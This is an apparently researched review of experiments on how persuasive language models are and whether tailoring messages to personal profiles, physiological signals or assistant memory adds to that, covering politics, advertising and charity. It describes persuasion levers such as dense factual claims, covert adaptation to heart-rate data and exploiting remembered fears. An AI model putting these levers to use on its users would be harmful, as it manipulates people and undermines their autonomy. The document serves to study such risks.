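Before language models, a campaign that wanted a hundred versions of a letter had to pay people to write them. Now the extra versions cost very little, and Teeny calls the result "the industrialization of influence".

A persuader with more messages to choose from could gain more from tailoring. Suppose a language model writes a third message, C, which moves group 1 by only 2 points but group 2 by 8. Its average effect is 5, the same as A's, so the best generic effect doesn't change. But sending A to group 1 and C to group 2 gives an average of 7, which raises the gain from tailoring from half a point to two. The profiles also don't need to be as accurate. The average effect with these two messages is 3 + 4*p*, so tailoring beats the best generic message as soon as the guesses are better than chance.

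But the model can also improve the generic message. If it writes a message D that moves everyone by 7 points, perfect tailoring reaches only 7.5, and the gain is back to half a point. Early experiments fit this second possibility better. Neither *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* nor *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that tailoring had a clear advantage over a single good generic message.

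Language models can also adapt during a conversation. Whoever writes Tom's letter has to know in advance that he worries about his weight, while a chatbot can ask him why he still smokes and respond to his answer. Because it can do this without a profile, a profile adds less. A profile would probably help most with things that people don't bring up. Daniel, in the loan example, would be unlikely to tell a lender that he feels he is failing his children, but his assistant already has this information.

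## Does tailoring make language models more persuasive about politics?

In the largest experiments so far, tailoring made language models slightly more persuasive. Without a profile, they moved people's political opinions by 8.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a profile added less than half a point. Smaller experiments seem to disagree, with results ranging from a large advantage for tailoring to none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments compared.

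### Debating against GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues had participants in the US debate either another person or GPT-4. Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear uniforms, from 1 to 5. A website then paired them with an opponent and randomly assigned them a side to argue, regardless of what they believed. After about ten minutes of opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions, participants rated the proposition again. Some opponents received the participant's profile, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to use it to choose more convincing arguments.

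The best-known result is that GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than a human without one in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. This is not the share of people whose minds it changed. Ties can easily happen on a five-point scale, and if they made up a third of all comparisons, for example, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 43% of the total and the human in 24%.

The 64.4% is another way of expressing the 81.2% increase in odds. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of comparisons and the human in 35.6%. Dividing 64.4 by 35.6 gives odds of 1.81 in GPT-4's favour, which is 81% higher than the odds of 1 for two equally persuasive opponents.

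Neither figure isolates the effect of the profile. Converting the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without a profile in the same way puts the version with a profile ahead about 60% of the time. The confidence interval runs from 49% to 69%, and Salvi and colleagues accept in their correction that this comparison alone can't establish an advantage from personalisation.

The debates were also an unusual way to persuade someone, because participants had to argue for a position themselves. In most groups they tended to end up closer to the side they had argued for, but not in the group that faced GPT-4 with a profile. Personalised GPT-4 may therefore have succeeded partly by stopping people from persuading themselves. Its advantage over human opponents was no longer statistically significant on the topics people felt most strongly about.

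It isn't clear how GPT-4 used the profiles. Its writing style was much the same with and without them, so the researchers suspect that it raised different points. Human opponents did no better with a profile than without one, but they had no extra time to read it and decide how to use it.

### Tailored messages against a good generic one

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts ran a larger test in 2023, described in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. The 8,587 US participants first answered questions about themselves. While they waited, GPT-4 wrote a political message of about 200 words for each person except those in a control group, who read no message. Some people got a generic message, and others got one tailored to between one and nine of their characteristics, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Another group got messages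 tailored to characteristics they didn't have.

The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinions, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Tailored to the wrong profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
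| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages were slightly less persuasive than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.23). They did significantly worse on two issues, China and NATO. They did slightly better on digital privacy, but so did the messages tailored to the wrong profile, which means a good fit between message and reader can't have been the reason.

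For NATO, the apparent benefit of tailoring depended on the comparison. A campaign would have done best by sending everybody the generic message, but a message tailored to the right profile moved opinions 4.7 points further than one tailored to the wrong profile. If the researchers had compared only the two tailored messages, as many earlier studies of targeted advertising did, they would have reported a large benefit from tailoring.

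Tailoring messages to more characteristics didn't clearly make them more persuasive. Each extra characteristic was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which was not statistically different from zero, and messages based on nine characteristics did no better than messages based on one. No characteristic was clearly more useful than the others.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that neither tailoring an argument nor turning it into a conversation made it much more persuasive.

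These experiments could have missed a small benefit from tailoring. They also mostly tailored messages by putting personal details into a prompt, which is the easiest method but may not be the best.

### Three ways of giving a chatbot a profile

Hackenburg and colleagues addressed both problems in their experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, which appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. The sample was big enough to detect a very small effect, and they compared three technical methods:

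- **Prompting.** The chatbot's prompt included the participant's initial rating of the issue and their own written explanation of it.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. About half of these came with a profile, which contained the same rating and explanation plus nine other details, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
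- **A personalised reward model.** This model used the same profile to choose among 12 or 20 draft replies at each turn.

For each method, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations that used a profile with similar conversations that didn't. They then averaged the results, giving more weight to more precise estimates, according to an earlier version of the paper.

Tailoring added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, about 5% of the effect of an untailored conversation. The added effect was similar for all three methods and never exceeded one point.

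Several other changes made a bigger difference, as the table shows.

| Change | Extra persuasive effect (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Giving the model a profile | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Adding a reward model to an open model | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, not the August 2024 one | 3.5 |
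| Having a conversation with GPT-4.5, not reading a message it wrote | 3.6 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.5 points probably come from changes OpenAI made in later training. A routine update to a popular assistant may change its persuasiveness far more than access to a profile does. The estimate for computing power is less certain for commercial models, because their developers train them in different ways and the researchers couldn't separate the effects.

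The reward model also helped commercial models much less than open ones, adding only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that commercial models produce more consistent drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The same problem could have limited the personalised reward model. If all 12 drafts make roughly the same argument, knowing the reader's age or party won't help much in choosing between them.

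### More facts, and more false ones

The researchers also gave each chatbot one of eight strategies at random. Some of these were other ways to tailor the argument to the listener. Moral reframing appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's views before making the case. Both did worse than the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Presenting a lot of facts and evidence worked best.

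This result fits the broader pattern in these experiments, in which what the chatbot said about the issue mattered more than how well it adapted to the person. It doesn't show that the listener-focused strategies work poorly in general, because people may find sympathy less convincing from a machine than from a canvasser.

To study this pattern, the researchers measured what they call information density, the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation. For example, "The policy costs the average household £200 a year" counts, but "The policy is unfair" doesn't. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

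Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of opinion change, so a profile added about as much as one or two more claims. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that the extra claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, and a chatbot told to use evidence may also sound more confident or write longer replies. Participants may also have been impressed by the quantity of evidence without taking much of it in.

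The same changes tended to make the chatbots less accurate. The researchers had a model with web search rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

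The researchers found no evidence for one possible explanation, that false claims are more persuasive, perhaps because a model can invent exactly the statistic it needs. When they told a large open model to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it didn't become more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims also didn't persuade people better once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

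The false claims therefore look more like a by-product. A model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation may run out of facts it can state reliably and start adding false ones. The test with made-up information was weak, though, because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. A chatbot that produced many more falsehoods, or more skilful ones, might get a different result.

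Accuracy and persuasion don't always conflict. Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations made them about 5 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness roughly unchanged. But someone who only wants to persuade has little reason to keep a model accurate. The researchers also picked out the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions, training and use of a profile. The average effect of these conversations was 15.9 points, rising to 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

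### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

If models are persuasive mainly because of how much information they provide, they should do well even against skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18,978 text conversations. The AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, were told to provide information.

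The AI models' opponents had strong incentives to do well. One group had come through a four-round persuasion tournament. Another consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions and how much further the AI models moved them.

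| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness could have been due to chance. We should expect this if information is what matters, because at 0.30 points per claim, 1.6 more claims would add only about half a point, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

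The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write replies of about 51 words and wait as long as a human would. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. The researchers changed length and speed together, so we don't know which mattered more. But the result suggests that the AI's advantage came from delivering more material, not from being better at finding the one argument that would move a particular person.

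The AI was also more persuasive than human persuaders on all ten issues and with nearly every group of listeners the researchers examined. Tailoring has little to add when one approach works on almost everyone, as it did here.

In the final experiment, the persuaders tried to raise real money for the charity Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because the conversations took place in text, and much of their skill lies in talking to people. Even so, the result shows that the effects extend beyond answers on an opinion scale.

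### Adapting to a racing heart

All the profiles so far described fairly stable facts about a person. But a voter who usually enjoys an argument may be too tired for one tonight, and a persuader can't tell from someone's age whether the last point annoyed them. A persuader who could follow changes in mood and energy would know when to press on and when to try something else.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested tailoring based on heart rate and pupil size, which they measured with a virtual-reality headset. Each of their 24 participants had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held on subjects such as education and the cost of living. In two of these conversations, the model received the headset data and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants didn't learn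 about this until halfway through.

In the first half of the session, people rated the adaptive chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7, compared with 2.33 without the signals. Across the whole session, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. The average difference was 0.57 points on a 1–7 scale, or about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale.

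That is more than twenty times the added effect of a profile in the *Science* study, but the two numbers are hard to compare. The smaller experiment's confidence interval runs from the equivalent of 1 point to 18 points. Small experiments are also more likely to produce a striking result by chance, and they often exaggerate the effects they find.

A bigger problem is that the researchers changed two things at once, giving the adaptive chatbot both the signals and instructions to think about the person's state. The instructions alone might have made it more persuasive. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the ordinary chatbot. People may have found it more convincing because it made statements and asked fewer questions.

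In an earlier test, Wei and colleagues asked four judges whether they could see signs of emotional adaptation in the chatbot's replies. The judges almost always saw such signs when the model had both the signals and the instructions, but only 15% of the time when it had the instructions alone. This shows that the signals changed what the model wrote, but the model may still have misread them, since a racing heart can mean anger, interest or discomfort from the headset.

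A better experiment would give some participants a chatbot with the same instructions but another person's heart rate, like the messages tailored to the wrong profile in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. If that chatbot were just as persuasive, the benefit would have come from its style and not from responding to the participant's state. Until someone runs that test, momentary states are a plausible target for persuasion, but there is no good evidence that targeting them works better than targeting traits.

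### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent conflict disappears when we compare chatbots that had a profile only with chatbots that didn't. Salvi and colleagues' estimate of that difference is uncertain enough to also be consistent with a very small benefit, so it doesn't contradict the *Science* study.

In a letter responding to Hackenburg and Margetts, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that tailoring messages to simple demographic details was bound to produce a weak result, and that rich psychological information might work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) call this puzzling, because decades of research show that traits such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes. They add that real campaigns have access to these details but usually don't have psychological profiles.

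The *Science* study makes it less likely that tailoring has small effects only because the profiles contain too little information. Its chatbots had each participant's own explanation of their view on the issue, which is probably more useful for changing their mind than a personality score, but the gain from tailoring was still below one point. Months of private conversations could still reveal something that a short written answer doesn't.

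Models may also make poor use of information about readers. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 represented the groups it was writing for inaccurately or too simply. A message for "a Democrat aged 70" might then appeal to a stereotype that the actual reader finds off-putting. The tailoring in their experiment was slight. People who read a tailored message were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say that it would appeal to someone somewhat like them. Both sides of the exchange agree that the model may not have tailored the messages enough.

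If this were the main problem, training a model to use profiles should have helped. But neither fine-tuning nor the personalised reward model did noticeably better than putting the information in the prompt. This is evidence against the explanation, though newer models might learn to use the same information better.

The strength of the generic message explains more of the results. If a good piece of evidence moves most people in the same direction, the model can use it on everyone. Tailoring can even make a message less persuasive if the model replaces that evidence with something chosen to suit the reader. This could have happened with the messages about NATO and China, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

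It could also explain why Tappin and colleagues found a larger benefit from targeting political video ads. A chatbot can answer objections and add facts without a profile of the user, but a video ad can't do either, so choosing the right ad for each viewer matters more.

### Do the experiments understate or overstate the risk?

These experiments may understate how persuasive tailoring can be. The profiles were small compared with what an assistant's memory might hold, and most people talked to the chatbot only once or twice, so the experiments can't show what happens when someone has come to rely on an assistant over months. Participants also knew they were taking part in research, with rare exceptions such as a covert experiment on Reddit. Hackenburg and Margetts say their own result may be a lower bound on the effect of tailored messages.

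The most capable models in the *Science* study, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, also date from early 2025. The later trials against debaters used newer models but weren't designed to measure the effect of tailoring. A model that is much better at predicting how a particular person will react could use the same profile to persuade them more effectively, and the evidence so far doesn't rule this out.

The experiments probably also exaggerate how much AI could change people's politics, because participants were paid to take part. In real life, many people would ignore a chatbot that brought up immigration policy. Participants in the *Science* study needed to send only two messages to be paid but talked for an average of seven turns over nine minutes, so they seem to have been interested. But people who sign up for online surveys may be more willing to do this than a typical voter. Hackenburg and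 colleagues describe getting people's attention as a critical bottleneck.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If a single short conversation initially moved someone by 9 points, a shift of 3 or 4 points would remain a month later.

Participants also heard only one side. In an election, a voter who talked to one party's chatbot might also see the other party's ads, or ask a different assistant whether its claims were true. Much of the effect could cancel out if both sides had equally persuasive AI, but not if only one side had it or if a popular assistant favoured one party.

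These problems affect the total persuasive effect more than the added effect of tailoring. Payment, the lack of an opposing side and people's awareness of the experiment were the same whether or not the chatbot had a profile, so they would tend to cancel out when we subtract one result from the other. For the same reason, the researchers expect the relative sizes of effects to carry over to other groups better than the absolute sizes.

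Attention may be an exception, because one of the main ways tailoring could help is by making a message feel relevant enough to read. An experiment that pays everyone to read the message or talk to the chatbot can't measure this. Suppose a generic invitation to discuss a policy gets 2 in 100 people to start a conversation, and a tailored one gets 3. Even if the conversations were equally persuasive, the tailored campaign would change opinions by 50% more in total. Nobody has measured whether tailored AI-written invitations draw in more people in a real election, so 0.43 points is a good estimate of what a profile adds once someone is listening, but not of tailoring's full effect in a campaign.

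## Does tailoring change what people buy and give?

Shops and charities can count what people spend and give, so it should be easier to test tailoring on buying and giving than on opinions. But most experiments with AI-written messages still rely on what people say, such as how persuasive they find an ad or how much they would pay for the product. These answers can differ from what people actually buy or give.

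### Ads written for a personality

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report four studies with a total of 1,788 people. They gave early OpenAI models one-line instructions, for example to write an iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" or a climate speech for people who value loyalty. Participants judged the messages and filled in questionnaires about their personality, politics or moral values.

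Of the 33 effects the researchers tested, 20 were statistically significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Extraverts consistently preferred the ads for extraverts, and people high in openness preferred the ads for open people. Matching ads to conscientiousness worked for iPhones but not for sneakers, and matching them to agreeableness never worked. Climate speeches about loyalty, fairness and authority did better with people who held those values, but speeches about care and purity didn't. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the ads to different personalities made no significant difference.

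Many of these tests, like the earlier cosmetics experiment on Facebook, compared ads written for opposite personalities, so they don't show that a tailored ad works better than a generic one.

The effects on how much people would pay or give were less consistent. In one study, people were willing to pay $33 more for an iPhone advertised to extraverts for each standard deviation they scored higher on extraversion. In another, each standard deviation in how liberal people were was associated with giving an extra $2, out of a possible $100, to politicians whose speeches appealed to liberal values. Participants in both studies saw several versions of the message, which may have drawn their attention to the differences. When 320 people saw only one version of each message, they still rated matched messages as more persuasive but didn't offer significantly more money. All these amounts were hypothetical,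 though they would still be useful to a seller who wanted to set individual prices.

Only the last study compared tailored ads with generic ones. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person two ads, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers, both aimed at that person's most extreme trait. People who saw the tailored Rome ad first would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw the generic one first, but the confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about $230. Once everyone had seen both ads, the average difference was $58. For the sneakers, the differences were about $5 and $2, and both could be due to chance.

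A city has more features to write about than a shoe does. The messages about Rome described its nightlife to extraverts, and sleeping in and ignoring schedules to people low in conscientiousness. The model did poorly with more than one trait at a time. When the researchers gave it a whole personality profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait in turn. A newer model might combine the traits better.

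### The same test with political ads

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used similar ratings to study political ads in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. They chose ten real ads from Facebook and predicted how much each would appeal to people high in openness. British participants rated ads as more persuasive when the ads fitted their own openness. GPT-3 and ChatGPT then rewrote ads to suit people high or low in openness. Matching still helped with ChatGPT's versions, but less than half as much as with the real ads. With GPT-3's versions, the effect could be due to chance.

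Simchon and colleagues call the effects rather small but argue that they could matter in a close election. In their simulation, better matching persuaded 2,490 more people out of every 100,000, but "persuaded" here means that people rated an ad above the middle of a five-point scale, not that they changed an opinion or a vote. Hackenburg and Margetts similarly point out that neither this research nor the study by Matz and colleagues directly measured a change in attitudes. Simchon and colleagues defend the ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. With that correlation, the ratings are informative but leave more than 80% of the variation in attitudes or intentions unexplained.

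### Better ads without a profile

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) first compared one-line phone ads written by GPT-3.5 with human-written ads from an earlier study. Each source provided one ad for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. When 400 people chose among the four ads, the AI ads received 51.1% of the choices, effectively a tie.

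People high in openness who saw the ad AI wrote for them rated their intention to buy the phone at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 among other people who saw the same ad. But they may just be keener on new phones, and the study can't rule this out because it had no generic ad for comparison. The ad for worriers did worse with worriers than with other people (3.77 against 4.15), though this could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that an ad that plays on people's anxieties can make them more cautious.

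A second study used general persuasion principles, such as expert endorsement and popularity with other customers, instead of personality traits. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 wrote the text, and an image generator made the pictures. A researcher with no advertising training picked the AI ads to use. Each of 800 new participants chose between an AI ad and a human-made ad based on the same principle, and 59.1% preferred the AI ad. The AI ads did best with expert endorsement (63.0%) but had no clear lead when the ads stressed that the offer was limited (51.5%).

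This doesn't show that general principles beat tailoring, because the second study also used newer models, added pictures and gave people two ads to choose from instead of four. Its human-made ads used the same principles, so the result is about how well AI makes ads. NYU Stern similarly reports that ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads made by human experts. If AI improves generic ads this much, tailored ads have to be more effective to outperform them.

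### Clicks on Facebook and WhatsApp

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested AI-written ads on Meta's platforms in the UK. The ads promoted a travel article from *The Guardian* to women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. For each group, one version adapted the tone, another added themes, such as nostalgia in the ads for older readers, and a third emphasised details from the article that the group might like. The researchers also ran a generic ad and a picture with no text.

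The table shows what share of the people reached engaged with each version, for example by liking, sharing or saving it.

| Audience | Picture only | Generic text | Tailored tone | Added themes | Chosen details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55+ | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

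None of the three kinds of tailoring significantly raised engagement overall, and the tailored tone significantly reduced it among older adults. Women and young adults engaged more with the tailored tone than with the generic text, but they liked the picture alone almost as much, so the generic text may just have been weak for those groups.

A survey of 800 other people found that women, men and young adults most often chose the generic ad as the most appealing. Yet on Meta's platforms, that ad had the lowest engagement of all five versions among women and young adults.

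As in the earlier Facebook experiments on personality, Meta's system decided who within each audience saw an ad, so the engagement figures don't isolate the effect of the text. El Fraihi and colleagues tested this selection by running the ads without specifying an audience. Meta showed the picture-only ad mostly to men (63%). Adding text in a tone meant for women cut the men's share to 54%. Emphasising details for young adults raised young adults' share from 41% to 49%.

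Tailoring backfired for older adults, who made up 14% of the people who saw the picture alone but only 8% when the text used a tone or themes meant for them. The version with chosen details made no significant difference. An advertiser can therefore steer an ad towards a group without asking the platform to target that group, but the platform may also show the ad less to the people it was written for.

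Tailoring did much better in a test on WhatsApp. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned customers of an online retailer to receive a tailored video, a tailored picture or a generic video. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025), the experiment included 21,328 customers of an Indian company that sells eco-friendly products. In the tailored videos, an AI-generated double of the brand's ambassador gave each customer a message based on their past purchases. If a customer had bought dishwashing liquid, for example, the double might greet them by name and suggest another cleaning product.

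The tailored videos raised the share of customers who clicked by 6.5 percentage points over the generic video and by 9.4 points over the tailored picture. The generic video therefore beat the tailored picture by about 3 points, so using video also mattered.

Unlike the advertiser on Meta's platforms, this retailer knew what each customer had bought and could message them directly. But its marketing staff controlled what the videos said, and AI only produced them. The effect may also wear off, because a video that greets you by name is a novelty and customers received only one. Clicks don't always lead to purchases, but the experiment shows that tailoring can win people's attention.

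### Ten cents for charity

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured real but very small donations. Each US participant could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among six cancer charities, each with its own short social media post. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a generic appeal, one tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to a very different person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

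In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, participants gave an average of 13.7% of their bonus to a tailored appeal and 11.1% to a generic one, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Having AI write the appeal made about as much difference as tailoring it, with AI-written appeals receiving 13.3% and the others 10.5%.

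All six charities competed for the same ten cents, so a tailored appeal could have taken money from the other charities without making anyone more generous. The researchers suggest that tailoring worked in the second experiment because its human writers addressed people like themselves, whereas in the first experiment academics wrote for many different groups. But the AI's appeals were the same in both experiments, and in the second there was no significant difference between how well tailoring worked for human and AI writers.

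In both experiments, appeals tailored to the wrong group raised less than correctly tailored ones but not significantly less than generic ones, so a wrong profile mostly lost the benefit of tailoring. The harm was clearer in how people rated the AI's appeals. In the second experiment, they rated the persuasiveness of its generic appeals at 4.94 out of 7, correctly tailored ones at 4.93 and wrongly tailored ones at 4.55.

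How accurate a profile must be depends on whether the charity wants likes or donations. Participants could also like or dislike each post, which the researchers scored as +1 or −1. The AI's appeals averaged 0.68 with the right profile, 0.46 with the wrong one and 0.65 with none. If the profile is right with probability *p*, tailored appeals average 0.46 + 0.22*p*, which beats the generic appeal only if *p* is above about 0.86. For donations, the same calculation gives a threshold of only about 0.04, because appeals written for the wrong profile raised almost as much as generic ones. Both thresholds are rough, since they depend on small differences that could be due to chance. The wrong profiles also differed from the participant on nearly every trait. An appeal that matched a user's age but not their politics would probably do better than these did.

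Other research on giving has also found a gap between how people feel about a message and what they do. Wei and colleagues describe experiments that varied the emotional language and personality of AI systems in conversations about charity. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

### Are products and causes different from politics?

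The table lists the main results that compare tailored messages with generic ones.

| Outcome | Experiment | Effect of tailoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated persuasiveness | Matz and colleagues | +0.43 out of 7 for Rome; no clear effect for sneakers |
| Choice of most appealing ad | El Fraihi and colleagues | Three of four groups favoured the generic ad |
| Likes, shares and other engagement | El Fraihi and colleagues | No significant gain overall |
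| Clicks | Kapoor and Kumar | +6.5 percentage points |
| Money people would spend | Matz and colleagues | +$117 for Rome; no clear effect for sneakers |
| Money people gave | Caffier and colleagues | No clear effect in one experiment; +2.6% of the bonus in the other |

Tailoring has had some clearer successes with products than with political opinions, and the evidence on charities is mixed. But the studies measured outcomes that are too different to show that tailoring works better for products. Political experiments that found little benefit, such as *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, measured whether opinions changed, so nobody knows whether tailoring a political ad would have made the participants click on it more often.

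When Matz and colleagues used the same ratings for iPhone ads and climate speeches, the gap between the two almost disappeared. In the study where people saw only one version of each message, matching had a standardised effect on perceived persuasiveness of 0.25 for the ads and 0.23 for the speeches.

Sellers have an advantage over political campaigns because they can change what they offer as well as how they describe it. The WhatsApp videos may have worked partly because they suggested products that customers had a use for, which would be helpful rather than manipulative. An AI assistant that remembers months of conversations could make even better suggestions, but the same knowledge would help it promote a hidden sponsor's product.

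## Does a long history with an assistant make its user easier to influence?

In most of the experiments so far, people talked for a few minutes to a chatbot they had never used before. An assistant that remembers a year of conversations with its user could influence them more, in two ways.

An assistant's memory could make its message more persuasive. In the loan example, Daniel's assistant has a record of his fear of failing his children, so it can choose an argument that plays on that fear. In the experiments on politics and advertising, this kind of tailoring mostly had small effects.

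Memory could also change how much weight Daniel gives to anything the assistant tells him. After months of conversations, he may trust it, confide in it and consult it before he asks his sister. "I'd take the loan" might then persuade him, even if the same words from an unfamiliar chatbot wouldn't. Researchers have to follow people over time to detect this, and they have to separate the effect of memory from the effect of talking to an assistant every day.

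### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days, about topics such as setting boundaries with someone and planning a difficult conversation. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that kept nothing between sessions, one that had a summary of the earlier sessions, or one that had a description of the person based on an intake survey. Participants rated the chatbots with a summary (*d* = 0.67) or a survey description (*d* = 0.79) as much more personalised than the one with neither.

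The researchers registered their main outcomes in advance, which prevents them from picking out the most striking results afterwards. They also corrected the main results for the number of tests, but not the exploratory results, which are therefore more likely to be flukes. The table compares each personalised chatbot with the ordinary one.

| Outcome | Type of result | Memory | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
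| Closeness to the chatbot | Preregistered | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Self-reported disclosure | Preregistered | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Regret about sharing information | Preregistered | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Preregistered | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking an expert for advice | Preregistered | No clear difference | +0.30 out of 7 |
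| Willingness to act on advice, first day | Exploratory | −0.34 out of 7 | −0.39 out of 7 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | Exploratory | +0.48 suggestions | No clear difference |
| Disclosures counted in the chat logs | Exploratory | Rose faster | No clear difference |

Participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot by choosing one of seven pictures. Closeness rose by about 0.15 steps per session in all three groups. Averaged over the five days, it was 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without personalisation. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of −0.23 to +0.28 steps for this difference, so memory can't have had a large effect on closeness within five days.

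People in all three groups also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. Daily contact therefore seems to have mattered more than memory. But every participant used a chatbot, and the topics changed from day to day, which may explain some of the rise. For example, planning a difficult conversation probably calls for more advice than describing an ideal relationship.

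Memory was still empty on the first day, so it can't explain why users were less willing to act on advice that day. The change over the following days is a better guide to the effect of a longer history. With the survey-based chatbot, the gap from the ordinary chatbot roughly halved by the fifth day, to about 0.2 points. With the memory-based chatbot, it shrank from 0.34 to about 0.26, a change that could easily be due to chance. Neither personalised chatbot overtook the ordinary one.

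On the last day, participants took a test of over-reliance. They listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, and expected ten cents for each valid use and a $2 bonus if every use was valid. They could open a list of 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. The researchers considered half of them impossible, including slicing bread and extending a wifi signal. Everyone saw the same suggestions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how people regarded the assistant.

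People who had used the chatbot with memory accepted on average about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group (*d* = 0.17), but not significantly more impossible ones. It would be fairly reassuring if memory made people more open to good suggestions and not to bad ones, but the result for plausible suggestions is exploratory, and the researchers didn't test whether the two effects differed. Some of the "impossible" uses are also debatable. For instance, a magnetised paperclip can serve as a compass needle.

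Whether memory increased disclosure depends on how the researchers measured it. When they asked participants how deep or intimate the conversations had been, memory made no difference. They also had a language model count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts that people revealed in the chats. This count rose in every group, but about 60% faster with memory, although the average difference over the five days narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.052). The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences. People may have shared more without noticing, perhaps because it is easy to continue a story when the chatbot has stored the beginning.

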